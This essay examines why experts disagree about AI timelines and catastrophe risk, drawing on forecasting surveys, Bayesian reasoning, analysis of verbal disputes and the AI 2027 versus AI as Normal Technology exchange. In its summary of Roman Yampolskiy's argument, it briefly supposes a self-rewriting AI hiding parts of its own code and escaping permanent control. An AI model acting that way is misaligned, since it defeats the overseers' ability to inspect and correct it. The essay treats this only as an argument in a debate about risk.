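# Why confident experts disagree about technological futures, and what helps to resolve such disputes

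## How far apart the experts are, and what they disagree about

Experts who have studied the same technology sometimes make forecasts that cannot all be right, and keep to them after hearing the other side. Chemists and engineers split this way over nanotechnology, and ecologists and economists over whether the world would run short of natural resources. The largest such dispute today is about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at most work, whether it could destroy humanity, and what anyone should do about it. Many participants put numbers on their views, which makes this dispute easier to study than the older ones. Three questions about it are why the forecasts differ so much, how the labels participants give each other affect the argument, and what helps to settle it.

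### When AGI arrives

Most of the forecasts that give a date are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Almost every forecaster uses a different, more precise definition, so a date means little without the definition and conditions attached to it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and practised forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an April and May 2026 survey about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts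 and 2047 for the panel's superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Both dates would be later if they included the chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100. The experts give their forecasts some thought, and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

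The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses AGI to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* ranging from a 35 to a 65 percent chance that it would arrive before 2028, so their median dates are around the end of 2027. They all expect an earlier milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, during 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. These forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

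The two sets of dates are about twenty-two years apart. The definitions do not explain the gap, since the earlier date is for the higher standard of skill. The condition explains some of it, because ruling out a slowdown brings any date forward. Timing may also contribute, because the panel answered in spring, whereas Lifland and colleagues say their biggest single source was a later report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check all of this, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

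New evidence did not settle the disagreement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted METR's finding but still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. That month the technology writer Ramez Naam drew a more skeptical conclusion from different data, the figures OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he concluded that the influential forecasts badly overestimate the length of real research task an AI can finish, and that the gap between forecast and practice is growing.

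A single person's uncertainty can cover most of this range. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Two people who both held these probabilities could end up on opposite sides of a public argument if one talked about the early dates and the other about the late ones.

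### How likely a catastrophe is

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a press report from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, gives the main results. AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

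In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About a tenth replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues. The question about extinction also counted outcomes in which people survive but are left powerless, so a 10 percent answer does not mean a 10 percent chance of extinction. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date for even odds that every occupation could be automated was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so wide.

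Among people chosen for their opposing views the spread is wider still. One study by the Forecasting Research Institute compared a concerned group with a skeptical group on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group put the probability at 0.25 and the skeptical group at 0.001. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from this 250-fold difference and asks how much of it is a difference of opinion at all. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI apocalypse.)

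### What a single probability leaves out

Each of these probabilities is a credence, the probability from 0 to 1 that a person gives to a claim. A prior is the credence a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. For example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median estimate of about 2030 for the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher before he read METR's report, and 2027 afterwards. His prior was the spread of credences he held before reading it.

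Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10 percent to each of a hundred events, about ten of them happen. Superforecasters are people who have forecast unusually well on questions that can be scored in this way. A study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody has a record like that on human extinction, and whether or not extinction happens, that single outcome cannot show that 10 percent was the right probability.

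People call someone "confident" either for giving a probability close to 0 or 1 or for being sure that their probability is right. A person can be confident in one sense but not the other. Someone may be sure that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and reject every argument for 1 percent or 50, while someone else says 99 percent and comes down to 60 after an afternoon's conversation. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a mild example. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved and that better models and evidence had left them "somewhat more confident", though still very uncertain. Their probabilities were moderate. Daniel Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, gave a 50 percent chance to the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029. Less than three months later they had brought their dates forward, in Lifland's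 case by about three years. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report.

A stated probability does not show how easily new evidence would change it. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. You could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, the proportion among the faces you have seen. But you have positive evidence of a star on only one of the six faces, so what Lohn calls the Belief is 1/6. Only two faces certainly have no star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance. Someone who has inspected the whole die and counted two stars will also say 1/3, but they have no more faces to see, while you will change your answer when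 you see a fourth.

The same method works for experts. Lohn splits a judgement into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. The concerned group's 0.25 could therefore stand for C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, as with a well-understood risk like the roll of a known die. It could also stand for C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, in which case the expert has almost no evidence either way and Plausibility is 0.997. In this second case, a new study that turned 0.004 of the ignorance into evidence against catastrophe would lower the probability from 0.25 to 0.125.

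The concerned and skeptical groups could, arithmetically, see an equally strong case for catastrophe. If C = 0.0005 in both groups, the skeptics reach 0.001 with N = 0.4995, and the concerned group reaches 0.25 with N = 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much they do not know. Lohn does not claim that this is true, and what the participants told the researchers suggests that they also disagree about the evidence. The concerned group took seriously the precedent of more intelligent species driving others extinct and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics held that sweeping changes tend to come slowly. But nobody asked either group how strong it thought the evidence was on each side, so the size of each component is unknown.

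The omission matters to anyone pooling expert opinion. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each judgement is ignorance, their evidence is mutually reinforcing, and the combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32. If the rest is instead certainty that no catastrophe will come, one common method (Dempster's rule) discards the combinations in which the experts contradict each other and rescales what is left. The combined Belief is then 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68), or about 0.04, which is about an eighth of the first result.

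Lohn concedes that the new quantities are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable", that different rules for combining them can give strange results, and that experts may estimate them less accurately than probabilities, which they have had more practice estimating. His practical proposal holds up fairly well despite these doubts, because it needs no special mathematics. He suggests that anyone who asks an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

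### More than two camps

At least four positions recur in the public argument about AI, though it often looks like a contest between people who worry about AI and people who do not. Some people, including Lifland and colleagues, expect a rapid transformation once AI takes over the research that improves AI. Others expect regulation, habit and the messiness of real work to slow AI's spread, so that its effects unfold over decades; the essay *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known statement of that view. Some fear a catastrophe that kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Others think present harms deserve the attention: disinformation, lost jobs, unfair refusals of loans, and the power that AI gives to large companies and states.

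Only the first two of these compete directly, and even they partly concern different things. Alexander distinguishes the date when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it does half of them. He gives a 50 percent chance that the second follows the first within ten years, so a person can expect both early AGI and slow economic growth, as many people seem to. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Opinion on which scenario was likely varied widely within every group. Yet even for rapid progress, according to Klement's summary in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4 percent a year.

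Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. A 2023 forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, sorts the best-known speakers into three clusters: optimists, who mainly worry that the world will miss AI's benefits; people who fear catastrophe; and people most concerned with how the powerful use AI. According to the post, a different cluster disagrees with the other two on each of three propositions.

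| Proposition | Optimists | Those who fear catastrophe | Those concerned with power and present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is likely within five years | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI poses an existential threat | No | Yes | No |
| Over-regulation is a bigger threat than under-regulation | Yes | No | No |

In the Munk Debate of 2023, a public debate on the second proposition, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued the same side for conflicting reasons. LeCun treated the dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could reach a threatening stage in the near term, and thought jobs and disinformation were more pressing. The post's author admitted in the discussion below it that the clusters are rough, since Mitchell had elsewhere accepted that existential risk was possible and only ranked it lower.

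Other commenters wanted more dimensions. The heads of the leading AI companies say that AI is very dangerous and build it anyway. One commenter suggested that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, differ less over the size of the danger than over how hard it is to remove. People who agree that the risk is real still disagree about policy, asking for anything from more research to a complete halt. A 10 percent chance of disaster can justify either, depending on what someone thinks would be lost in a halt and whether it would work. People can also oppose the same policy for different reasons. The post predicted that people concerned with present harms would welcome the European Union's AI Act as a start, and that both of the other clusters would oppose it, the optimists because it would stifle innovation and those who fear catastrophe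 because it left the main danger alone.

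## Disagreements about words and disagreements about the world

When two experts give different dates for AGI, they may mean different things by the term. A verbal dispute is a disagreement that disappears once both sides say what they mean by a word. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), takes an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk stays between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to one side, then behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so the dispute ends once someone draws this distinction.

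The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real dispute between another. If two people agree that the man circled an animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, they disagree about the world. A dispute can also be partly verbal, when people use a word differently and also disagree about the facts. Chalmers points out that agreement can be verbal too, when two people accept the same sentence but understand it differently.

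### Banning the word

In Chalmers's method of elimination, both sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about. The sentence has to be part of the original argument, which roughly means that reasonable people would agree on the original question once they settled this one, whichever way they settled it. If the two sides find such a sentence, they have a real disagreement and a clearer way to state it; otherwise they were probably arguing about the word. For example, people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet have little left to dispute once they can't use "planet". But people who argue over whether free will is possible in a deterministic world may still disagree about whether anyone in such a world is morally responsible.

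For questions about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions, one for each meaning. Suppose one person says that AGI will arrive by 2030 and another says it won't. The first uses Scott Alexander's definition, AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. The second uses the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter one, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Call these AGI-1 and AGI-2. If both people expect AGI-1 in 2029 and AGI-2 in 2040, they disagree only about the word, but if one expects AGI-2 in 2028 and the other in 2050, they disagree about AI itself. The AI Futures Project and the Institute's expert panel disagree in this second way.

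People given the same definition can still interpret it differently. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to the Romanian press report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from Playtech, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 3.9 percent thought it impossible. The sample is small, but even in a large one, two researchers with identical opinions of today's systems could answer differently because one requires a wider range of tasks than the other. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to ask the respondents which tasks they think current AI can't do.

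"Intelligence" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the ability to do well on tests, or the ability to learn unfamiliar work as fast as a person and to cope when something goes wrong. Someone who calls today's AI intelligent and someone who denies it may agree that it has a lot of the first ability and less of the second. Any remaining disagreement is probably about how well test scores predict performance in a real job, or whether AI needs the second ability before it can take over scientific research. Researchers can investigate both questions without deciding what intelligence is.

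Some arguments about words are worth having. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, where a great deal can depend on what counts as murder or marriage. The Institute's AGI forecast is another case. It depends on whether most of the panel will agree that the AI described exists, so a forecaster must predict how people will apply the description as well as what AI will be able to do. People can also be too quick to dismiss an argument as "just semantics". *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later philosophical paper, puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who says this about a careful debate, because saying so amounts to telling the participants that their argument was pointless.

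### How wording changes forecasts

The surveys by AI Impacts show how much the wording of a question can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The dates for a 10 percent chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

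This is odd because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. The gap was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It narrowed to 56 years in the latest round, which gave dates of 2042 and 2098.

Grace and colleagues point to two other differences between the questions that may have contributed. Only the task question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before respondents estimated when every occupation would be automated, they had to give estimates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

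A second comparison gives stronger evidence that wording alone can move a forecast. AI Impacts randomly split its respondents into two groups. It asked one group how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and asked the other how likely it was within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Both groups saw the same definition, but the first gave even odds of it arriving within 17 years and the second within 34. The gap between those dates, about 2040 and 2057, is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since 2022. But even the later date was earlier than the combined forecast in 2022, so researchers really had changed their minds.

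Answers to questions about danger also vary with how the question is asked. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. These results don't contradict each other, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something that seems likelier or nearer.

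People who quote the forecasts can add to the confusion. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the task dates had received far more coverage than the occupation dates, so many readers have seen only the earlier ones. People also sometimes misdescribe the later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although AI Impacts had told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. The abbreviation HLMI also has two meanings. AI Impacts uses it for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for human-level machine intelligence, AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The median date in the AI Futures Project's forecast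 was 2030. Comparing that with AI Impacts' 2047 as if both were forecasts of the same thing would exaggerate the disagreement.

Even careful forecasters can misreport their own question. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that its average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and doing years of research in weeks. The experts had been asked to estimate what share of the panel would pick this scenario, out of those offered, as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. An expert who was sure that AI would fall a little short of the rapid scenario but come closer to it than to the slower ones would give the scenario itself almost no chance and still expect most of the panel to choose it. The Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its post about the panel, after criticism in which the blogger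 titotal seems to have played an important part.

### What podcast guests disagree about

How much of the public argument about AI is verbal? Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the exact points at which opposing arguments part ways. They sorted the premises of each argument into five types:

- definitional premises, about what a word covers;
- factual premises, about what is or was the case;
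- forecasts, about what will be the case;
- causal premises, about what leads to what;
- evaluative premises, about what is good or bad.

They used nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and premises, adding unstated premises that the argument seemed to need. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

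On three topics, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models then judged whether one person could hold both. If not, the pair counted as a contradiction, and the models looked for incompatible premises behind it. An incompatibility was a root if settling the others would not remove it.

The table shows the average percentage of roots of each type. The percentages in brackets are those expected if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it. The figure for values under relationships covers all incompatibilities, not only roots.

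| Topic | Opposed pairs that contradict each other | Causes | Forecasts | Facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 82.0% of 9,182 | 40.1 (28.6) | 25.7 (10.7) | 19.0 (38.6) | 11.1 (16.6) |
| Jobs | 36.9% of 2,358 | 37.8 (29.0) | 47.8 (18.9) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.7 (15.8) |
| Relationships | 25.7% of 1,030 | 42.3 (24.0) | 10.7 (12.1) | 6.9 (34.2) | 33.4 (25.6) |

On existential risk, optimists and pessimists usually contradict each other, mostly over how AI will develop and what would follow. Definitions account for at most about 4 percent of the roots of disagreement on this topic, and almost none on jobs, because the four types in the table cover the rest. This is evidence that neither dispute is mainly about words. On relationships, about three-quarters of the supposedly opposed pairs were compatible. For example, one guest may say that AI companions relieve loneliness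 and another that human company is better, and both can be right.

The study probably undercounts verbal disputes, though. Speakers left about 40 percent of their definitional premises unstated, compared with about 5 percent of their forecasts, so the models had to guess many definitions. The procedure also drops pairs of conclusions that one person could hold together. If two guests sound opposed only because they use a word differently, a model that interprets them correctly will drop the pair before identifying the cause of their apparent disagreement.

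Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. Evidence could settle those causal questions. But they also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average is an emergency if it hurts some of them badly, and that depends on their values about what society owes the people who lose out. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argues that conversation with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he thinks human company is worth more, so neither would have to change their mind if a larger trial confirmed the effect.

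The third pair is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, which would let engineers add guardrails at each stage. He also expects many groups to build AI, and thinks the good systems can fight the rogue ones. He says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that turbojets became safe through decades of refinement, without anyone first inventing a general principle of safety.

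Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and he compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. Permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, because one failure is enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Mathematical checks of a program can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself could hide parts of its code elsewhere.

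Koçak and colleagues found seven incompatibilities between these arguments and traced them to three roots:

- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable;
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

The other four, including the clash between the turbojet and the perpetual motion machine, depend on the first root. The study classifies the last root as factual, but both men could accept the same history and still disagree about whether it is a fair comparison for AI.

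Part of this disagreement may be about words, which the models missed. LeCun says the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee safety forever. An engineer could believe both, since airlines manage the risk of engine failure without guaranteeing that no engine will fail. If both men avoided the words "control" and "safe" and gave a probability of disaster in the next hundred years, their answers would show how far apart they are. A large gap would probably remain, because Yampolskiy doesn't think people could recover from an AI failure as an airline can from an engine failure.

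*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, gives some independent support for the finding on jobs. It compared the company's staff with American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups disagree greatly about what AI will do, but they seem to have similar views about how that would affect employment. However, Anthropic was surveying its own employees, and both groups could be wrong about the effect on employment.

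The podcast study still has limits. One host chose all the guests and asked the questions, and his interest in technology may have led them to talk more about mechanisms and less about values. Guests may also have reasons they didn't give on air, and Koçak and colleagues claim only to analyse what people said. Two doctoral students checked the models' work on thirty summaries and fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments, a clear improvement on an earlier version. But they compared the arguments with summaries that were also written by models, and they did not check the later judgements about which arguments contradict each other.

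Some of those judgements look doubtful. The economist Paul Krugman said that current automation is no different in kind from past shifts, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that talk of AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models labelled these views contradictory but identified no premise on which the two men disagreed. The relationships debate is also so small that its excess of disputes about values and definitions could be due to chance. The broad result for existential risk is more secure, because the excess of causal and forecasting disputes is large and remains after a statistical check that allows for the same conclusion appearing in many pairs.

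### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The best test of what clarifying terms can achieve comes from two groups of writers who clarified theirs together. Their papers, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts something more like electricity or the internet. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but that the difficulty of putting it to use will limit its effects more than any lack of ability will.

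In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he and the two groups published in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They began by defining "strong AGI", a term whose different meanings they said had caused "substantial confusion". They used it to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do almost everything people do just as well, but faster and more cheaply.

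With that definition, most of the dispute over the word "normal" went away. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists. When AI takes over one task, people will move to another, and when it automates one part of research, some other part will limit overall progress. Both sides also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. This second agreement is a small concession, because strong AGI is by definition better than people at switching to new tasks, so displaced workers would have far fewer tasks to move to.

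Other agreements were about the world. Both sides thought AI would probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They agreed nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They thought rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous. They also wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. People who expect very different futures could therefore support many of the same laws.

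One of the agreements is close to what Chalmers calls verbal agreement. Both groups accepted that AI will be at least as important as the internet, but the words "at least" covered two different views. Narayanan and Kapoor meant that AI would be roughly as important as the internet. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will pass through that stage very quickly and then become more important than any earlier technology.

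Several disagreements remained after both sides had defined their terms:

- **How AI could reach strong AGI.** Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory by enlarging today's models. It would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit its speed. The authors of *AI 2027* think current developments are leading towards it.
- **What automated research would do.** One side expects it to set off an explosion in AI's abilities. The other expects shortages of things that better software can't supply, such as real-world data, to slow it down.
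- **What benchmarks show.** Both accept that a high score doesn't make AI equally good at the job, but they disagree about the size of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.
- **Whether other safeguards can make up for poor alignment.** The authors of *AI 2027* think they can for weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in them.

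None of these depends on the word "normal". "Strong AGI" is harder to separate from the facts, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a property of a system together with its surroundings. This way of defining the term leads them to predict that a company that trained a brilliant model in isolation would still not have AI that can do nearly everything people do.

The two sides no longer agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. They agreed on this in November 2025, when the median dates of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had medians around the end of 2027. Their definition had hardly changed, so they had changed their minds about AI.

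Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that there is no middle ground between the two views, and their position on self-improving AI helps explain why. If the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the laboratory, even AI that designs its own successors can't get around them and the decades-long forecast holds, but if it can, the forecast fails completely. In a passage quoted in the joint statement, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI starts to improve itself. But they also say their view could remain useful if strong AGI arrived slowly.

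The *AI 2027* note to the joint statement leaves more room for something in between. It says that AI will gradually stop being normal as it approaches strong AGI, and that if the transition is long, this may happen somewhat before strong AGI arrives. A reader's comment on Asterisk's page describes such a case, in which AI automates 60 or 70 percent of AI research but people still have to supply the new ideas. Under the joint statement, this would be normal technology as long as research sped up but "not dramatically". METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed could fall on either side of that line, because the statement doesn't say how large an acceleration would be dramatic.

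## Starting beliefs and the choice of historical comparison

People who agree on what a forecast means can still disagree because one of them thought it much less likely to begin with. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the credence someone should have after learning something new. It is simplest with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A credence of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, and a credence of 0.1 percent is odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

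*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, if a medical test comes back positive for 90 percent of people with a disease and 9 percent of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the skeptical group put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the concerned group put it at 25 percent. Suppose one person from each group reads a report of evidence that is 10 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe will happen as if it won't. The skeptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1 percent. The concerned person's odds rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77 percent. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them triples, from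 about 25 percentage points to about 76.

The concerned person's odds were 333 times the skeptic's before the report and still are after it. To bring the skeptic up to the 25 percent where the concerned person started, the report would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 333. Several weaker independent findings could have the same effect, because their likelihood ratios multiply.

| Independent findings, each with a ratio of 10 | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
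|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| One | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| Two | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| Three | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| Four | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 |

Enough evidence brings the two people's credences close together, but the gap between them widens at first. After the second finding, an observer might conclude that the skeptic was refusing to consider the evidence, even though the skeptic's credence had risen about ninetyfold.

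### Which past cases to compare

Doctors can get a prior for a disease by counting how many people have it. But AGI has no past cases to count, so forecasters look for past events that seem similar. The set of cases a forecaster treats as comparable is called a reference class, and different classes can give very different priors.

Economic growth is a good example. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for about 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Someone who starts from that history will find a forecast of 20 percent growth close to absurd. But income per person barely grew for most of the last ten thousand years, so someone who starts from the longer history knows that growth has sped up enormously at least once. The economist Matt Clancy argued the skeptical side in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk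 with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. He accepted that past accelerations were a good reason to give another one some chance, but pointed out that people don't usually attribute any of them to a sudden influx of intelligence.

Even people who agree that AI is like earlier technologies have to decide which ones. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises two comparisons by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. If AI is like the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and if it is like the digital technology of the late 1990s and early 2000s in the United States, it will add about 0.8. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) compares Anthropic's economic scenarios with other precedents. Broadband internet added about one point to American growth in the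 late 1990s, taking it to around 5 percent, close to Anthropic's "substantial" scenario of 5.4 percent. The nearest comparison for the "extreme" scenario of 15.4 percent is China's rise from poverty over a quarter of a century, but China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, which the richest countries can't do.

The argument about catastrophe draws on two precedents, slow technological change and the extinction of less intelligent species. A technology spreads when people find uses for it and buy it, so they have time to notice problems and can stop buying, whereas a species spreads by competing for what it needs, whether or not its rivals approve. Someone who chooses one of these precedents has therefore already taken a position on whether AI will act for itself, which is one of the main points in dispute.

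### The outside view and the inside view

Psychologists call a forecast based on a reference class the outside view, and a forecast based on the details of the case the inside view. Daniel Kahneman, who developed the distinction with Amos Tversky, illustrated it with a textbook he was helping to write. His team looked at its own progress and expected to finish in about two years. When he asked how similar teams had done, a colleague recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years to finish the textbook.

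In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether this method works for AI. Hanson took the outside view. He had estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 under farming, and every 15 under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months, so Hanson also predicted an enormous change. But farming and industry had spread through many groups who copied and traded with one another, and he expected the next change to spread the same way, without any single project taking over the world.

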